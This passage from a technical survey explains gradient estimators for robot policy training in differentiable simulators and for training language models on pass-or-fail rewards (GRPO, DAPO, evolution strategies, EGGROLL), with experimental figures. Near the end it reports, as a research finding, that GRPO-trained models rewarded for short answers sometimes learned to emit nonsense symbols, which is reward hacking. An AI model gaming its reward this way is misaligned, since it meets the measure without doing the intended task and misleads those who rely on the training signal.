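where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 and V(s_N) is the critic's estimate of future reward from the final state. Each window starts where the previous one ended, so training still covers the whole run.

The critic biases the gradient if its slope is wrong, but not if its values are all off by the same constant. Suppose γ = 0.99 and N = 32, so γ^N is 0.72. If raising a parameter by one unit moves the final state by 2, and the critic's slope is 0.5 where the true slope is 0.8, the gradient is off by 0.72 × (0.5 − 0.8) × 2 = −0.43.

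The critic can also help with jumps. It learns from sampled rewards, which include the effects of every jump after the window, so its slope can reflect boundary terms that a pathwise derivative would miss. Jumps inside the window remain a problem. (Mixed estimators such as IVW-H and DDCG add score-function estimates to deal with these.)

In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) measured the effect of window length using a method based on SHAC. They trained a single policy to make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid imitate 40 recorded human motions. The scores below are after 1.5 hours of training, and a perfect score is 1.

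| Window (steps) | Score |
|---|---|
| 16 | Every run diverged |
| 32 | 0.815 to 0.841, but one run in four collapsed |
| 64 | 0.869 |
| 128 | 0.839 |

With the shortest window, the critic's estimates diverged. The longest window was stable, but its updates were so slow that training completed only half as many.

### Cutting the window at a contact, or softening the contact

A fixed window can still contain stiff contacts, such as violent collisions. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) introduces AHAC, which adjusts the window length during training to keep these contacts out of the derivative. In one test, AHAC settled on 29 steps. Shortening SHAC's fixed window from 32 steps to 29 improved its rewards, but less than adapting the window did, so the best length probably changes as the policy improves.

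Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bundled Contact Gradients* that ending the window at a stiff contact discards direct information about how actions affect later motion. For example, a jumping robot's push-off determines its whole flight, but if the window ends at the push-off, the policy learns about the flight only through the critic.

SHAC and AHAC are now mainly useful as baselines. On the one-legged Hopper in the Brax simulator, *∇PO* reports final returns of 42 for SHAC, 1,063 for AHAC and 3,589 for PPO. SHAC and AHAC ran with their published settings, which their developers chose for a different simulator, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

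Zhang, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive Barrier Smoothing for First-Order Policy Gradient with Contact Dynamics*, keep the window and soften the contact. They set the product of gap and force in the complementarity rule to a small positive number µ instead of zero, which acts much like the barrier in the last section. A large µ biases the gradient, so they raise µ only when a body is close to contact. The contact solver already works through a decreasing series of µ values, so near a contact they take the derivatives at an earlier stage, where µ is larger.

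If the policy doesn't amplify differences, the bound on the gradient's variance grows as H⁴L^(4H), where H is the window length and L is an upper limit on the factor by which one simulated step can stretch a small difference. With L = 1.1, lengthening the window from 16 to 32 steps raises the bound about 7,000-fold.

They also bound L itself, by a quantity that goes to infinity as µ goes to zero. This second bound can be very loose. For a single contact, the softened force follows the same curve as the free box's movement under the barrier, and its slope stays bounded however small µ is. The experiments are better evidence. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, µ = 10⁻¹⁰ gave little bias but slow learning, µ = 0.01 led to a lower final return, and the adaptive rule struck a better balance.

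### Ten copies of a hard landing

Soft contact causes trouble later, when the policy has to control a real robot. The simulator that Aditya and colleagues use multiplies each contact impulse by

1/(1 + exp(−κd)),

where d is the depth to which the foot has sunk into the ground (negative above it) and κ sets the stiffness. With d in metres and κ = 50, a foot 1 cm above the ground still receives 38% of the impulse. With κ = 300 it receives 5%, but the derivatives are much steeper.

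Their method, *Bundled Contact Gradients*, keeps κ high and averages derivatives only at hard contacts:

1. At each control step, the program checks whether any contact force exceeds 400 newtons, which is more than the robot's weight.
2. If one does, the program makes ten copies of the robot. It shifts the position of the contacting foot by random noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and its velocity by noise of 2 cm/s.
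3. All ten copies take the same action. After one control step, the program averages their states, and the policy uses the average to choose the next action for all ten.
4. After two control steps, the simulation continues from the average state. The backward pass averages the derivatives of the ten copies.

The derivatives of individual copies often differ sharply, but their average varies much less. On a jumping motion, averaging lowered the variance of the policy gradient across the simulated robots. Averaging also changes the forward simulation, because if some copies slip and others don't, their average is a state that the original simulator might never produce.

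Averaging slopes can't recover a boundary term, so the method requires a continuous contact model. The contact also can't be too steep, or all ten copies could miss the steep part. At κ = 300, most of the change in impulse happens within about 6 mm of the surface. If the foot starts at the surface, all ten copies land outside that range only 0.2% of the time. At κ = 3,000, the range would shrink to 0.6 mm, and all ten would miss it 61% of the time. The averaged gradient would then have the same empirical bias as the pathwise estimate on a narrow ramp.

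Aditya and colleagues trained a simulated G1 to imitate four 15-second motions (run, jump, fight and dance), then tested the policies in MuJoCo, a different simulator, with five runs per motion.

| κ in training | Falls in 20 runs | Extra foot penetration in the training simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.6 to 13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 | 8.1 to 10.8 mm |
| 300 | 0 | 2.9 to 3.4 mm |

All of these policies used bundling, so the table shows only the value of stiff contact. The evidence for bundling is that plain SHAC stalled at a low reward with stiff contact, while the bundled version matched PPO's rewards with less than a tenth of the samples.

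The average position error of the robot's body parts in MuJoCo was:

| Motion | Bundled gradients | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 34.1 cm | 42.8 cm |
| Jump | 18.6 cm | 18.0 cm |
| Fight | 13.5 cm | 34.3 cm |
| Dance | 18.5 cm | 19.0 cm |

Only the differences on run and fight are large compared with the variation between runs. The jump result also shows a weakness of the measure, because the PPO policy scored slightly better while keeping both feet on the ground.

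The policies trained with bundling then performed the motions on a real G1 without further training. The evidence for this consists of videos, without measured errors or success rates. *∇PO* reports that, on the same type of robot, two policies trained with simulator derivatives each completed seven trials without a fall.

### One sample against 131,071

SHAC stops training if the gradient becomes too large. When it was trained to imitate 40 motions, every run stopped this way within minutes. Lu and Chen traced the problem to single samples. In one batch of 131,072, the largest gradient was 2.2 billion times the median, while 99.9% of the batch looked normal. Even if all the other gradients had been of median size and pointed the same way, the largest would have been about 17,000 times their sum. SHAC scales down the whole batch, which leaves almost nothing of the useful gradients.

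The ∇Mimic method limits the size of each sample's gradient to three times the batch median and keeps its direction. It then uses the gradients to set a slightly better target for each action, and trains the policy towards those targets in several steps. ∇Mimic reached a score of 0.866 in 5.3 minutes and levelled off at 0.929. SHAC, with its stopping rule relaxed, levelled off at about 0.82 after three hours. Without the limit on individual gradients, every run of ∇Mimic collapsed within about 100 updates.

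The limit adds bias because it shrinks between 9% and 21% of the gradients. It works if the largest gradients are mostly noise, but it would fail on the narrow ramp in the step example. Most gradients there are zero, so the median is also zero and the rule would delete the few samples that carry the signal.

*∇PO* concludes that contact gradients fail because of these extreme samples, not because of bias. Its engine's derivatives match finite differences of individual simulated steps, but that doesn't rule out missing boundary terms, which appear only in the average over many runs. The task contains a jump, because a fall ends the run and forfeits all later reward. ∇Mimic adds a smooth penalty that starts before the robot falls, rather than differentiating the fall itself. In an earlier version of the method, removing all special treatment of falls changed the score by at most 0.01, so this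 jump seems to matter little.

### Learned models that check their own gradients

Many simulators provide no derivatives, so *SuperMimic* (2026) trains a neural network to predict such a simulator's next state, then backpropagates through short runs of the network. The network's derivatives are smooth, but they may differ from the simulator's. *∇PO* compared exact derivatives with those of a good learned model, using the same policy design and the limit on individual gradients for both. After 4,000 updates, the score was 0.883 with exact derivatives and 0.869 with the learned model's.

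Learned derivatives are less trustworthy when a robot arm handles objects, because the objects stick, slide and hit walls. *Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains its model to estimate where the model's gradients are reliable. At 2% of simulated steps, the program restores the state, nudges the action in two opposite directions and compares the results. It labels the model's gradient reliable if the gradient points roughly the same way as the measured change and both nudges leave every contact in the same mode. The model learns from these labels to predict a reliability ρ between 0 and 1 for each step.

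Policy training uses ρ as the probability of continuing to trust the model. If three successive steps have ρ = 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, their rewards get weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.18, ignoring the discount. The critic's value estimates get the remaining weight, mostly after the unreliable second step. Restricting ρ to 0 or 1 gives a rule much like AHAC's.

The policy had to move objects along given paths. On combinations of contacts absent from training, it succeeded 57.8% of the time. This fell to 52.4% with a hard cut-off at contacts and to 44.7% when the program always relied on the model. The drop with the hard cut-off supports the objection that AHAC discards useful information. On a real arm, the full method succeeded in 43 of 60 trials and PPO in 22.

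### Do fewer samples mean less time?

A method can use fewer samples and still take longer to train. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares PPO with SAC and TD-MPC2, which need fewer samples but don't use simulator derivatives. With 2,048 simulated robots in parallel, PPO often reached good performance first.

Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison between training with simulator derivatives and training with PPO. With derivatives, their policy learned to trot from 100,000 samples in 108 seconds, using one simulated robot at a time, and then worked on the real robot. PPO needed at least 128 simulated robots and 17.7 minutes. The table compares training with derivatives against that PPO run.

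| Simulated robots | What it achieved | Samples per update | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned to trot | 128 times fewer | 1.8 minutes (9.8 times less) |
| 4 | Matched PPO's velocity tracking | 32 times fewer | 2.3 minutes (7.7 times less) |
| 16 | Matched PPO's overall cost | 8 times fewer | 4.3 minutes (4.1 times less) |

With 64 robots, training with derivatives took 17.2 minutes and was no longer faster. These runs used a ten-core processor, so PPO could not benefit from running thousands of simulations at once.

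When each sample takes a lot of computing time, the savings in samples and in total time are closer to each other. He et al. reached the same success rate as PPO with 12.7 times fewer simulator steps and 10.2 times fewer GPU-hours. Each step included rendering camera images, which took up most of PPO's computing time.

*∇PO* provides the strongest evidence that derivatives save time, because it compares PPO and ∇Mimic on the same fast simulator and graphics processor. PPO took 5 hours to reach a score of 0.721 on the 40 motions, and ∇Mimic took 1.5 minutes. Training took 4.7 times as long with derivatives from a slower simulator, which would still be about 7 minutes. Three longer PPO runs, equivalent to 14 to 17 hours, ended at 0.782.

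This advantage doesn't hold for every task. With tuning for each task, the method reached 80% of the best return sooner than PPO on 14 of 16 standard control problems. PPO was faster on the Brax versions of Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. With the same settings for all 16, the method had a higher final return than PPO on only 10.

Motion imitation is also unusually well suited to training with derivatives, because the reward changes with every small movement. If a reward comes only at the end of a task, its derivatives are zero in any window that ends before then. The policy then depends on the critic, which, like PPO, has to learn from sampled successes. For a cart that earns a reward only once its pole is upright, *∇PO* used a window of 128 steps instead of the usual 8, and four of five runs succeeded.

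## Training language models on pass or fail rewards

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. When a checker grades the answer as right or wrong, pathwise gradient estimates are zero. The expected reward is still smooth in the model's weights because the probability of each answer changes smoothly with them.

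Sampling the tokens makes the expected reward a smooth function of the weights. Under *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token, the reward is a step function of the weights, so smoothing it requires adding noise to the weights instead.

### Several answers to one question

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a standard method for this kind of training, puts the noise in the tokens. It is a score-function estimator whose baseline comes from other answers to the same question:

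1. Draw G answers from the current model and grade them.
2. Compute the mean r̄ and the standard deviation s of the group's grades.
3. Give answer i the advantage (rᵢ − r̄)/s.
4. Multiply the score of every token in the answer by that advantage, and update the weights.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward r̄ is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is 0.433. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the tokens in a false step also get 1.73 if the final answer is right.

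If all the answers in a group get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the group gives no gradient. If the model answers a question correctly with probability 0.01, a group of 16 answers has a 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85% chance of containing no correct ones. A group of 64 reduces this to 53%. Easy questions have the same problem, because when the success probability is 0.99, most groups contain only correct answers.

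The training method *DAPO* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, and samples until the batch is full. At a success probability of 0.01, getting one such group takes an average of 6.7 groups of 16, or 108 answers. The discarded groups had zero gradient, so filtering doesn't change the average direction of the update. Filtering works like using a larger batch, with the size increasing when questions are hard. A question that the model never answers correctly still contributes nothing.

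DAPO's extra sampling takes time. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which describes a multimodal model, changes the resampling and cuts the time per training step by 53%.

### Biases from normalization

Dividing by s changes how much each question counts. Let D be the average score of the right answers in a group minus the average score of the wrong ones. The group's gradient estimate is s²D without the division and sD with it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes all three methods in terms of s. GRPO keeps the division, Dr. GRPO removes it, and DAPO removes the groups where s is zero.

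| Right answers out of 8 | Weight without division (s²) | Weight with division (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The division raises the weight of a group split 7–1 from 44% to 66% of an evenly split group's weight. The average size of the advantages is still greatest in an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes nearly decided questions as getting the largest advantages, but this is true only of the one answer in the group whose result differs from the rest.

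Averaged over many large groups, the normalized estimate is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the success probability. Going from 1% to 5% on one question raises this objective by 0.25, while going from 50% to 60% on another raises it by 0.20, although the second change produces more right answers. With a single question, the two objectives have the same maximum. The bias matters when raising the success probability on one question can lower it on another.

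Small groups weaken the effect. In the limit of large groups, the division scales the gradient for a question with p = 0.01 five times as much as for one with p = 0.5. With groups of 16, the ratio is only about 1.9, because most groups for the harder question give no gradient.

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, whereas the true gradient adds up the tokens' contributions without dividing. Each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 500. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this may partly explain why answers grow longer during training, and finds the same bias in several open-source PPO programs. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") drops both divisions.

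In one short test, the biases made little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with a billion weights for 80 steps on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems. Two runs of Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544, compared with 0.526 for standard GRPO. The gain was no larger than the difference between random seeds, though 80 steps may be too few for a length bias to build up.

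### Biases from clipping

Like PPO, GRPO can make several updates from one batch. After the first, the answers no longer come from the current model, so GRPO multiplies each token's advantage A by the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and limits the ratio by maximizing

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

The gradient is zero when A is positive and ρ is above 1 + ε, or when A is negative and ρ is below 1 − ε.

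The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token with 1% probability stops getting a gradient once it reaches 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise to 100%. A rare token that begins a better line of reasoning therefore gains probability slowly. DAPO raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged, which *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes as a way to encourage exploration.

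Using a separate ratio for each token adds another bias, because it ignores how the probability of the preceding text has changed. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.001, no token comes near the limit, but the whole answer has become 2.7 times as likely. Neither bias affects the first update on each batch, when every ratio is 1.

### Putting the noise in the weights

*Evolution strategies* (ES) perturb the weights instead and need no backward pass. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion:

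1. Make N copies of the model, adding independent normal noise σεᵢ to all the weights of copy i.
2. Let each copy answer the same questions greedily, and record its average reward.
3. Subtract the mean of the N rewards and divide by their standard deviation to get Zᵢ.
4. Update the weights by (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ, where α is the step size.

This is the normal-smoothing estimator with normalized rewards. The program needs little more memory than running the model, because it stores only the random seed for each copy and regenerates the noise from it.

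The main test was Countdown, where the model combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. ES used 30 copies of the model and the same settings for every model, while the researchers tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each one. All the methods evaluated the same number of training samples. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the seven models.

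| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Groups without signal probably explain part of the first row. If the smallest model had a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly, 97% of its groups of 30 answers would contain no correct one. Changing the weights can produce answers that the original model would almost never sample.

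### EGGROLL and very large populations

Graphics processors work fastest when they apply one weight matrix to many inputs at once. In ordinary ES, every copy has its own matrices, which removes this advantage and keeps populations small. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solve this with a method called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, the noise for a matrix W is the product of two random vectors, abᵀ. For an input x, the perturbed layer computes

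(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x).

All the copies share W, and each adds a correction that takes little computation. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. EGGROLL runs at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batched inference. The update sums the noise from thousands of copies, so it isn't restricted to low-rank changes even though each copy's noise has rank one.

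Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned RWKV-7 models with EGGROLL and compared the results with GRPO's, using the same hardware for the same time. On Countdown, with one processor and a model of 1.5 billion weights, EGGROLL reached 35% and GRPO 23%. EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers in parallel and GRPO only 64. EGGROLL also did better on GSM8K, with eight processors and a model of 7 billion weights, where it could generate 8,192 answers in parallel and GRPO 256.

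A model with 14 billion weights, trained for 12 hours on 32 processors, improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. On HMMT, a harder competition, its score rose only from 11% to 13%. These results have no GRPO baseline because GRPO's optimizer needed too much memory.

These comparisons favour EGGROLL because RWKV, a recurrent network, uses a fixed amount of memory per answer, which leaves room for many copies. On Qwen models, whose memory use grows with the length of the answer, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well.

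ES can also train models that have no useful derivatives. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers. With 1,048,576 copies, the model encoded test text at 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional network trained by backpropagation with the same batch size. But the ES training took about 180 times as many processor-hours.

EGGROLL's noise is not normally distributed, although its update formula assumes it is. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove that the average update can therefore differ from the gradient of the smoothed objective, and may not be the gradient of any function. They construct an objective where the average update moves away from a maximum. For quadratic objectives, the average update is exact. Rank-one noise also adds very little variance (0.098% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix).

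The paper's own version, LOO-ROLL, replaces EGGROLL's mirrored pairs with single evaluations and uses the average score of the other copies as a baseline. As with the step function earlier, this makes better use of each evaluation. For the same training time, LOO-ROLL scored higher than EGGROLL on GSM8K by 2.9 percentage points with a model of 1.7 billion weights, 14.1 points with 8 billion and 7.9 points with 14 billion.

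### What each kind of noise averages over

GRPO gets its noise from sampling tokens, so it averages the reward over many answers from one model. Apart from the biases above, this raises the chance that a sampled answer passes. ES adds noise to the weights and raises the average reward across the answers of many nearby models, so it favours weights that still work after a small random change.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for ES to exploit flaws in the reward. When they rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce nonsense symbols unless a penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with ES didn't do this in their runs, even without a penalty.

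With token noise, the variance should grow with the length of the answer, as it does with the number of actions in a control problem. But tokens that the model is almost sure of add very little, so the number of uncertain choices matters more than the total number of tokens. Measured at the model's output layer, a choice between two equally likely tokens contributes 0.5 to the score's mean squared norm, while a choice between tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% contributes 0.002.

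With weight noise, the variance of the gradient estimate doesn't depend directly on answer length but grows with the number of weights d. For a linear reward and N copies, the random part of the estimate is about √(d/N) times as long as the true gradient. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as long. GRPO avoids this growth because backpropagation computes how each weight affects the probability of each token, whereas in ES the effect of every weight has to be estimated from 30 rewards.

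### Why 30 copies can be enough

Nearly all the movement in ES is random. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) show that a random walk would cover a distance of α√(dT/N) in T steps. For their model with d = 4 billion weights, N = 30 copies and α = 0.00075, this formula predicts distances of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats this random walk as a reason to search only a small space built from directions already known to reduce the loss. Yet Hoy and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues improved their models by searching the full space, and researchers have offered several explanations for this.

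Qiu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need only a few dimensions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting a few combinations of weights can work as well as adjusting every weight. But ES adds noise to every weight without identifying which combinations matter, so a low dimension helps it only if moving the weights in the other directions does little harm.

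Another possibility is that good models are common near the original one. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested random changes to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights and found that the share of changes that improved accuracy grew with model size. They made thousands of randomly changed copies, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. With equal computation for training, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES, though each answer took 50 times as much computation. Some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

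ES can improve a model even when few or no copies beat it, so finding better copies can't be the whole explanation. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles with 30 copies per step. The model kept improving even though, for most of the run, nearly every copy was worse than the model it came from. Reducing the noise produced more copies that beat the original but slowed progress. Moving towards only the best copy also worked less well than moving towards the weighted average.

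Their explanation relies on curvature. In billions of dimensions, all the noise vectors have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's reward by a similar amount. Subtracting the mean removes this shared loss, and the remaining differences still show which directions are better. With a quadratic model of the reward, the expected gain from one update is roughly

αc − α²K/(2N),

where c measures the useful slope and K is the total downward curvature over all directions. Only the second term depends on the number of copies. If αc is 0.010 and α²K/2 is 0.06, one copy gives a loss of 0.05, six break even, 30 gain 0.008 and 300 gain 0.0098. The random movement can be thousands of times longer than the useful movement, provided that most of it is in nearly flat directions. In the Sudoku runs, the measured gain per step did level off at about 30 copies.

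Larger models may need fewer perturbed copies per update. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared populations of 8 to 64 copies on GSM8K. After 300 updates, the reward with 16 copies was within 0.01 of the reward with 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but 0.035 lower for a model with 0.5 billion. Three model sizes and one task are too few to establish a general rule.

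Some failures of small populations come from normalization. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) used two mirrored pairs of copies per step. Pass or fail grades often produce ties. With 16 questions per step and a 1.5-billion-weight model, the two copies in a pair got the same number right 19% of the time, so both pairs tied in only about 4% of steps. Even so, accuracy collapsed on both tasks at all three model sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. With two pairs, normalization turns even a tiny difference between them into a full-sized step. Without normalization, no run collapsed, and the 1.5-billion-weight model reached about 55% on GSM8K. Ba and colleagues, who used 32 copies in their main experiments, got higher rewards with normalization than without.

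### Evolution strategies against GRPO in 2026

Other tests have not shown the large lead that Qiu and colleagues reported for ES on Countdown. Hoy and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 200 examples from each of four tasks, using 30 copies of the model for ES. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
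| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES won all four with 300 steps, but on Countdown it led by only about 4 points.

Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, with 32 copies for ES and groups of eight answers for GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, on harder mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of questions each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 32 attempts. The averages cover six tasks for the first three models and four mathematics tests for the fourth.

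| Model | Before training, 1 / 32 attempts | GRPO, 1 / 32 attempts | ES, 1 / 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO did better than ES in every comparison with one attempt but worse in every comparison with 32. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already succeed, which makes a single attempt more reliable but leaves less variety. The 7-billion-weight model did slightly worse on single attempts with ES training than with no training. Users who can check many answers, for example by running tests on computer programs, would benefit more from ES than users who see only one.

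The random walk may also affect skills outside the training task, since directions that are flat for one task may not be flat for another. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on their four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports more forgetting with ES than with GRPO.

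Ba and colleagues attribute that result to overfitting on a small training set. In their own runs, ES moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did but mostly preserved performance on other tasks. Hoy and colleagues also used small training sets, so their MMLU result doesn't show whether the random movement or the overfitting caused the loss.
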